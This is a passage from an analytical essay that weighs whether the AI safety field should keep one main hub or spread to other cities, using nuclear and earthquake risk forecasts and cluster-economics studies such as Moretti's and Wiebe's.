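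The insurance argument depends more on the chance that London itself would be hit. A monthly risk of 0.067 per cent comes to about 0.8 per cent a year, and 18 per cent of that gives London a yearly risk of 0.14 per cent. At that rate, a second hub is never worthwhile in the splitting table, even though the estimate dates from one of the tensest months in decades. Well-informed residents would have been safer than the city itself, because the forecasters expected three quarters of them to leave in time.

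Longer-range forecasts lead to a similar conclusion. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, or about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year if spread evenly over the period. These estimates include wars between India and Pakistan, which would not destroy a hub in California. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* from 80,000 Hours is more pessimistic, with a 20 to 50 per cent chance of nuclear war within a hundred years, or 0.2 to 0.7 per cent a year, though not every nuclear war would reach a hub.

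These numbers are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Scoblic (2022), in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, objected that a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia has no historical precedent from which to forecast. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the eight estimates for London ranged from 0.02 per cent to 0.000000005 per cent for the month; the highest was four million times the lowest.

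Such disagreement helps the case for insurance somewhat, because a few high estimates can dominate an average. If a funder sees a one in ten chance that London's yearly risk is 5 per cent, and otherwise accepts 0.14 per cent, the average is about 0.6 per cent. That is just high enough to justify splitting if the surviving half were worth nearly as much as the whole. But anyone who puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 5 per cent probably expects it to reach the other hubs too.

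The danger in 2026 is hard to compare with that of 2022 because no one seems to have published a newer forecast for the hub cities. In June the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads, slightly fewer than a year earlier, but warned that they were moving weapons from storage onto delivery systems (AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*). In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia repeated that nobody should fight a nuclear war. They promised to discuss the risks, but gave no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

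Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that nuclear risk can change quickly in a crisis. In 2022, American agencies put the chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, and in 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones. *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (2025), by the forecasting organisation Sentinel, reported that the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon within a year was rising slightly. Even so, the risk to London would have to be more than three times the March 2022 estimate for ten years for a second hub to be worthwhile as insurance.

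Bunn also points out that a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up. It comes to 9.5 per cent over a century, but only 1 per cent over ten years. People who expect very powerful AI within a decade have less reason than most to spread out for protection that takes a century to become valuable.

### Earthquakes

A big earthquake in the Bay Area is far more likely than a nuclear attack. The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) put the chance of one of magnitude 6.7 or greater before 2043 at 72 per cent. In September 2026 ABC7 San Francisco reported new calculations that raised the chance of an earthquake of around magnitude 7 in the next 30 years to more than 74 per cent. The Inertia gives the survey's new figures for the main faults as 25.5 per cent for the San Andreas, up from 21.9, and 34.3 per cent for the Hayward and Rodgers Creek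 system on the east side of the bay, where Berkeley is.

A 74 per cent chance over 30 years implies about 36 per cent over ten. That is nearly four times the hypothetical risk in the insurance example, but an earthquake doesn't remove a hub in the same way. The magnitude 6.9 earthquake of 1989 killed 63 people in a region of several million. An AI safety organisation is more likely to face a damaged office, staff without homes, and weeks without power or transport.

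Suppose everyone in the Bay Area would lose three months of work in an earthquake. With a 36 per cent chance of an earthquake over ten years, the expected loss is 0.09 years out of ten, or 0.9 per cent of output. Moving half of the people to London would save half of that, about 0.45 per cent, but would reduce output by 4.6 per cent. Unless earthquakes do several times more damage than this, they justify securing bookshelves and keeping copies of data elsewhere, but not starting another hub.

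### Disasters that strike several hubs

London, Washington and the Bay Area are all in NATO countries, so a nuclear war that destroyed one might well destroy the others, despite the ocean between them. *Ukraine Post 8*, which goes through the London forecast step by step, puts the danger in New York at about the same level as in London. The risks that nuclear war poses to the best-known hubs are therefore closer to linked than to independent.

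| Shock | Where it would strike | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Large earthquake on a Bay Area fault | Berkeley and San Francisco | Nearly all survive, but many can't work for weeks |
| Nuclear war between NATO and Russia | Probably London and Washington, perhaps the Bay Area | Many who stay die, while most who leave early survive |
| Stricter American visa rules | Every American hub | Some foreigners have to work elsewhere |
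| Failure of the main funder | Nearly every hub | People lose salaries but can look for other jobs |

Distance between hubs protects best against an earthquake, which does the least lasting harm to people. It protects poorly against a nuclear war and hardly at all against the loss of a shared funder. Political changes are the strongest reason for a second hub abroad, because they usually leave people alive and free to travel. An engineer who loses the right to work in San Francisco needs another city with colleagues and employers, and London already has both.

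### Whether the survivors could carry on

The value of a surviving group also depends on how the disaster affects everyone else. If a single bomb destroyed London and the AI companies in California kept going, safety researchers in other cities would have as much reason to work as before, and losing the London researchers would set the field back. The field would survive, because researchers already live in several places.

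A commenter on the plan for havens argued that a world made poorer by full-scale war would slow AI development more than alignment research, because AI development needs much more capital and alignment theorists could go on with little more than paper. A war might therefore give the field decades of extra time, during which a few experienced researchers could be very valuable. The commenter thought archives could not replace these researchers because their intuitions were hard to learn from documents. Another reader, alarmed by this reasoning, asked why people shouldn't fear that the commenter would try to cause such a disaster.

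Much of today's AI safety work couldn't continue after such a catastrophe. Researchers who test current models for dangerous abilities need the models, electricity and chips. People who advise governments need governments that still have time for AI. In the 2017 discussion, one effective altruist noted that global health work would also nearly stop after a disaster in the movement's home countries, because nobody there would have the means to help people far away, and thought preserving information and speeding up the recovery would be more useful. Anyone proposing a haven full of alignment theorists would also have to justify it over simply keeping more people alive, which is ALLFED's purpose.

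Refuges in the southern hemisphere may offer less protection than they seem to. Boyd and Wilson looked at 38 island nations and found that only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could still produce 2,200 kilocalories of food per person per day after the worst modelled nuclear winter. Australia would have enough food for another 85 million people and New Zealand for another 4 million.

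New Zealand depends on imported fuel, machinery and spare parts. Boyd and Wilson warn that if world trade ended, its industry could gradually break down until people lived roughly as they did in the eighteenth century. A researcher who had moved there would probably have enough to eat, but might spend the next decade on practical work such as repairing farm machinery instead of doing research.

### Cheaper protection

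An organisation can protect its staff without moving them. By 2022 ALLFED had a pocket-sized response plan, a telephone chain for assembling its crisis team, and a live map of where its staff were. It activated the team on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, while most of the staff carried on with their normal work. Spending one working day per person per year on such preparations would take about 0.4 per cent of an organisation's time, less than a tenth of what splitting a hub would take.

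Individuals can also prepare with little effort. One rationalist let people sign up for an email that he would send if he decided to evacuate. Others suggested deciding in advance which events would make them leave, such as fighting between nuclear powers or a coup in one of them. Deciding early should also reduce the overreaction that people feared in 2022, since they wouldn't have to debate the threshold while frightened.

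Evacuation fails if there is no warning. The pessimist in the February 2022 discussion attributed part of the risk to accidents, such as a radar fault that leads one side to launch in error, and expected no signs beforehand. Only people who already live outside the target area are safer from such an attack, which favours Denkenberger's suburbs. Living there means losing little contact with others, whereas moving to a new hub on another continent means losing a lot.

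Spreading copies of records costs even less. The plan for havens compares paper, which could last more than 500 years if kept dry, with compact discs, which might last 50, and a commercial Arctic archive meant to last more than 1,000. The writer suggested sending kits to people around the world and paying them small grants to store the contents safely. One reader had already reformatted a long book of Yudkowsky's essays to make it cheaper to print, and printed several copies in the hope that some would survive.

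A havens project could harm the movement even if no disaster came. Another reader pointed out that films usually make villains of the rich people who escape on an ark while everyone else dies, and feared that press coverage would make effective altruists look like a cult. The planner hoped most people would see the difference between saving oneself and continuing research on humanity's behalf. An ordinary office in Sydney or Auckland would not raise this suspicion.

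Whether a southern hub is worth the lost output depends on who works there. Suppose ten people move from a hub of 500 to a southern city with no one else in their field. By Moretti's main estimate, each would produce 23 per cent less and the 490 left behind would each produce slightly less. The total loss would be about three workers' output, or 0.6 per cent of the field's. If the chance of losing every northern hub within ten years is 4.8 per cent, as in the linked case, the ten survivors would have to be worth about an eighth of the whole field to justify the move. Ten theorists might be worth that much if theory were the only work that could continue, but ten model evaluators almost certainly would not.

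If the office instead hires people who already live in Australia or New Zealand and would not have moved north, the hubs lose nobody. Such people exist, since Melbourne and Brisbane have had active groups for years and Sydney hosted a fellowship in 2026. A funder would then pay only for the office, and any protection it gives against a war in the Northern Hemisphere would be an added benefit.

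## Whether the debate used cluster economics well

People arguing over hubs have rarely made calculations like these. They borrowed economists' phrases, such as "network effects" and "returns to concentration", but eight of nine such claims in their discussions came without a figure or a study. The ninth came from the reader who said, only as an illustration, that the right city might multiply a person's impact by ten.

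### Phrases and figures

In October 2020 a LessWrong commenter called the benefits of centralisation "well known and hard to overstate" if the main goal was to staff MIRI, but thought many smaller hubs far better for spreading rationalist ideas. The next month Vaniver wrote of "significant returns to concentration" in getting work done, and to dispersion in recruiting. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* described the entire point of a hub as being near like-minded people and benefiting from network effects. In the 2022 proposal *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, Ahmid doubted that a "local network effect" could justify Bay Area prices for remote workers. In the comments, a German organiser used network effects to explain why groups at elite universities were livelier than those in Germany.

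The essay *Much EA value comes from being a Schelling point* argues that there is a lot of value in having everything in one place, using Silicon Valley as its example. The writer who proposed shared offices in more cities listed "significant benefits to agglomeration" among the objections but did not elaborate.

Another commenter said that GiveWell moved from New York to the Bay Area because of network effects. GiveWell itself gave a donor as its main reason, and someone on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested calling this "funders' effects" instead. The difference matters because a charity can see its donor by visiting a few times a year, but has to be based in a city to benefit from its labour market.

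The same people readily gave figures for things they could look up, but they described the main benefit of a hub only in words. In 2020 they compared housing costs (Phoenix's index was about a fifth of Berkeley's) and the population within a few hours' travel, about 65 million for Berkeley and 186 million for Washington. One commenter on *The rationalist community's location problem* recommended a published study of how much people in each American state trust strangers. *Effective Altruism in New York City introduction* reports that the city has 2.7 per cent of the US population but 14 to 20 per cent of its largest grantmaking organisations.

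An estimate of how much clusters raise productivity was available during the debate. Moretti had published it in a working paper in September 2019, and Works in Progress' *Clusters rule everything around me* quoted his results on 19 October 2020, while the rationalists were still comparing cities. By his main figure, a cluster ten times as large makes each person about 17 per cent more productive, a useful gain but one that is easy to overstate. Anyone who cited him then would also have repeated the errors that Wiebe later found, but a rough number would at least have made people ask whether the gain was closer to 17 per cent or 900 per cent.

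### From patents to safety research

Employees of private firms filed 90.9 per cent of the patents in Moretti's data, and university employees filed 4.1 per cent. Many AI safety researchers work for charities, universities or governments, so evidence about academics may apply to them better.

*Spatial organisation of French research from the scholarly publication standpoint (1999-2017)* (2020) tests the theory that research needs a large city with a "critical mass" of scientists. It compares the number of academic staff in 114 French places in 2014 with their publications around 2016. Output mostly followed the number of staff, and the few significant exceptions were small places where publications were hard to count. If safety research works the same way, splitting a hub would lose almost no output. But the comparison counts papers without measuring their quality, and unlike Moretti's work,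 it doesn't follow the same people from one city to another.

Papers are also an incomplete record of safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the field moves too fast for journals, and that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to write papers at all. Results that nobody writes up spread only through conversation, which makes living nearby more valuable. The French evidence and this complaint point in opposite directions, and neither gives an elasticity for safety research.

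### Cities and communities

The median computer science cluster in Moretti's study had only a handful of active inventors, so his clusters aren't too large to compare with a community of a few hundred. It is harder to decide which cluster a safety researcher belongs to, because there are several ways to measure this and they favour different cities.

Many economists relate productivity to the population of the whole city. *Defining urban agglomerations to detect agglomeration economies* (2016) cites a review that estimated a productivity gain of 3 to 8 per cent each time city size doubles. The estimates are lower when researchers account for people's skills, and lower in Britain than in the United States. By this measure, New York would make people in any field more productive than the Bay Area would, which hardly anyone in the debate believed.

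Moretti's Bay Area also covers the whole region, while the community that rationalists were defending lived mostly in Berkeley. One participant in 2020 said it was easy to visit people within Berkeley, but crossing the Bay Area took about as long as flying between European cities. An estimate for the whole region is decent evidence about changing jobs there but poor evidence about having friends within walking distance.

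### The next person to move

*The SF Bay Area* quotes a claim that moving there is among the best things a person can do to reduce existential risk. Even if that was true of the people who had already moved, it may not be true of the next person to move.

Moretti's elasticity implies that moving from the median computer-science cluster to the Bay Area raises output by nearly 60 per cent, but it applies only to the most prolific tenth of inventors. Wiebe's elasticity for everyone else implies that the same move lowers output by about 21 per cent. Both figures extrapolate far from the data, and the second may not be causal, but they show that an average for star inventors is a poor guide for a typical newcomer.

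Later arrivals may also find the best places taken. A Boston organiser described a clear divide in the Bay Area between people with access to the top workspaces and everyone else. Others said newcomers had struggled to make friends because many gatherings weren't open to the public. In the 2020 thread, an independent researcher who had left for Las Vegas reported renting an apartment 50% larger for about half the rent, so his savings would last long enough for him to try very different lines of research.

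The next person also has to be worth the higher cost. Gruber and colleagues assumed that wages make up 38 per cent of the cost of research, office space 5 per cent, and equipment and materials, whose prices don't vary by city, the rest. On that basis the Bay Area is only about 10 per cent more expensive than Boston. A safety charity spends far more of its budget on people. If it spends 90 per cent on researchers' pay and 10 per cent on offices, their figures make the Bay Area 39 per cent more expensive. (Kairos's top salary is 38 per cent higher there than elsewhere.)

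At Moretti's elasticity, the Bay Area's cluster would have to be about 125 times the size of Boston's for a charity to recover that difference. At Wiebe's figure for the largest clusters, it would have to be about ten times the size. This calculation leaves out the possibility that higher pay attracts better researchers, as well as any benefit of being near a particular company. Still, it would have given advocates of the East Coast a stronger argument than flight times did.

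### What the other city loses

A researcher who moves to a hub makes the people there slightly more productive and the people left behind slightly less so. Suppose a researcher moves from a group of 50 to a hub of 500. If a hub worker's output is 1, Moretti's elasticity implies that the researcher's own output rises from 0.856 to 1. The other people in the hub gain 0.068 in total and the people left behind lose 0.058, so these two effects nearly cancel. The field gains about 0.15 of a worker, almost all of it from the researcher's own improvement. If the researcher also organised the group, a few months without a successor could cancel that gain.

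Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, found a similar cancellation in the work of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and other infrastructure in a poor region from the 1930s. Its direct investments raised national manufacturing productivity, and the gains were worth more than the investments cost. But losses in the rest of the country offset the region's gains from clustering.

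Both sides made this mistake. Supporters of Berkeley counted what each new arrival added there, and supporters of new hubs counted what a lively office would add to Denver or Lisbon. Either can benefit one city while adding almost nothing to the field as a whole.

The cancellation doesn't always hold. Fajgelbaum and Gaubert, in *Place-Based Policies*, show that in a standard model people end up in the wrong places even if the elasticity is the same everywhere. In that case the best policy moves activity towards places with higher wages, which gives some support to the large hubs. The model also limits how much to pay for them, because the best subsidy for workers in a region, as a share of pay, equals the region's elasticity. With Moretti's figure, that is about 7 per cent. If Wiebe's estimates are causal, it would be 14 per cent in the largest clusters and 2 per cent in the smallest.

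### From having a cluster to building one

The elasticity shows what people gain from a cluster of a given size, but it leaves out the cost of growing a cluster to that size and the chance that the attempt fails.

Works in Progress is enthusiastic about clusters but pessimistic about creating them on purpose. It lists failed imitations of Silicon Valley, including Silicon Spuds in Idaho and Silicon Bayou in Louisiana. It says a new cluster needs an anchor organisation to attract the first specialists, a job market where people can change employers quickly, investors and facilities suited to the field, and a lot of luck. People proposing AI safety hubs rarely named an anchor. A LessWrong commenter came close by arguing that a hub needs enough serious organisations to employ people who have outgrown running a local group.

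The essay also contains an argument that supporters of new hubs could have used but didn't. New industries often settle in smaller cities, where engineers, managers and investors are close together and face less competition for attention. Carmaking, for example, began to concentrate in places such as Cleveland, Indianapolis and Detroit. AI safety is a young field, so it could still develop hubs in other cities.

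In November 2020 one rationalist guessed that trying to move the Berkeley community would set it back about five years, even if it survived. A contributor to *What equilibrium shifts would you like to see in EA* thought it would be easier and more valuable to fix Berkeley's housing than to organise a move, and noted that Open Philanthropy already funded campaigns for more building. This argument is sounder economics than most of the debate because it compares moving the hub with making it cheaper. But it leaves out how long the housing would take, which might be longer than some people in AI safety expect to have.

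### Living near the AI companies

Several participants argued that safety researchers should live in the Bay Area because its AI industry is strong. Moretti's data give this little support unless safety researchers count as part of the AI field. If they do, adding or removing a few hundred effective altruists would hardly change the size of the cluster.

Access to the companies' best models is a better reason to be close to them, but people get that access through a job there. The AI researcher David Krueger told Transformer that many of his colleagues feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, though some company employees have little more access than academics do. Living in Berkeley may help someone hear about Anthropic's or OpenAI's work sooner and get hired more easily, but it doesn't by itself let them use unreleased models.

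One participant in 2020 asked why nobody was discussing which organisations gained from being near each other. Others raised points that applied to only some people. For example, one pointed out that the Bay Area's high salaries are of little use to people who don't work in software, who by his estimate made up about half of LessWrong's readers.

### How small a hub can be

Advocates of spreading seldom said how many people a hub needs. In 2020 one wrote that a second hub required only "critical mass", without giving a number, and another proposed three to five main hubs as a compromise. The 2022 list of 21 candidates included no minimum size. But Scott Alexander guessed that rationalists might need 50 people. He had in mind the Free State Project, in which libertarians promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up.

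Moretti's formula has no minimum cluster size, so it can't supply the missing one. It implies that a researcher working alone produces about two thirds as much as one in a hub of 500, and that splitting 500 people into 20 groups of 25 reduces output by only 18 per cent. That makes many small hubs look like a tolerable substitute for one large one. But in Wiebe's corrected estimates, the smallest clusters gain almost nothing from growing and the largest gain a lot. If that pattern is causal, adding five people to each of ten small groups achieves much less than adding 50 to one large hub.

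Small groups were also so common that building a new hub looked easier than it was. In the 2019 EA Survey, only 17 of 350 cities had five or more highly engaged respondents, and six were enough for eleventh place. The analysts correctly remarked that a new community could therefore quickly rank among the world's largest, but six people are too few to create a job market.

Some participants did take size seriously. Vaniver thought the rationalists had probably never had enough people, or enough commitment, for several hubs. Someone replied that Berkeley's recruiting was to blame, since New York and Melbourne had once had plenty of members. The October 2020 commenter who favoured many hubs mostly wanted people to meet and spread ideas where they already lived, which a group of ten can do. It was a mistake to use the word "hub" for both a group like that and a city full of employers.

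### The American argument for spreading AI

Policy researchers make a similar case about the whole AI industry. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* objects that the Bay Area, Seattle, New York and Boston dominate American AI. It accepts, citing Marshall, that clustering can make an industry grow faster and more efficiently, but argues that spreading AI development would raise productivity in more industries, bring in more perspectives and help regions that have fallen behind.

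Its example of productivity is a maintenance system for mining trucks that U.S. Steel developed with Google Cloud, using data from its mines in Minnesota. The system could cut repair time by 20 per cent. This is a good reason to work with mining companies, but software developers can do that without moving to Minnesota.

The strongest evidence about perspectives is a study which found that 71 per cent of the patient data used to train certain diagnostic models came from California, Massachusetts or New York. A team in San Francisco could fix that by collecting data elsewhere. Another example is software developed in Ohio that made unfair predictions about Black defendants in New York, Florida and other states. This shows that a model can fail far from where people built it, but Ohio isn't one of the dominant centres, so the case doesn't show that building models in more places would help.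 Similarly, a second city would reduce groupthink in AI safety only if its people know or think something different.

The argument about poorer regions doesn't apply here. A government has good reason to care whether Iowa gets some of the jobs, but a charity trying to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing from employing people in Iowa as such.

Gruber and colleagues come closer to the hubs debate. They give two further reasons for a government to spread research. Spreading it insures against a disaster in one place, and voters may back science more readily if their own region benefits. The second reason might matter to AI safety, which depends on governments in many countries. But Gruber and colleagues did not quantify these benefits, as NBER's *Concentration of High-Tech Workers Has Benefits — and Costs* (2022) notes. So although the economists organised their case for spreading research better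 than the effective altruists did, they did not measure its benefits any better.

### What the calculation needs

To use cluster economics, a funder needs to know how much safety researchers' productivity changes with the size of their hub, how much moving costs, and how many people a new city would bring in who would not have moved to an existing hub.

A hub's effect on a researcher's output is measurable in principle. If Moretti's figure applies, moving from a group of 50 to a hub of 500 should raise output by about 17 per cent. If output otherwise tends to vary by about half from one period to the next, a study would need roughly 80 movers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the field probably has that many. However, people usually move because they have a better job, which would improve their work anywhere. MATS offers a cleaner comparison because its fellows have worked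 in Berkeley, in London or remotely depending on their mentor. Researchers could compare the later work of fellows whose applications were equally strong, though the mentors would differ too.

The loss from moving depends on who moves. A new organisation that hires locally loses almost nothing. If 30 people leave a hub for a new city and each loses two months of work, the field loses five years of one person's work, once. That loss is modest unless the new hub fails and they all have to move back.

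The number of new people matters most. For a city of 50 and a hub of 500, the earlier comparison of new and diverted workers implies a break-even point, before rent, of 7 to 21 new people, depending on the elasticity. The actual number could be anything from 0 to 50, and nobody proposing or opposing a hub has estimated it. Employers in Berkeley and London could start by counting the candidates who turned down jobs because they couldn't move, though this count would be too low because many people who can't move never apply.
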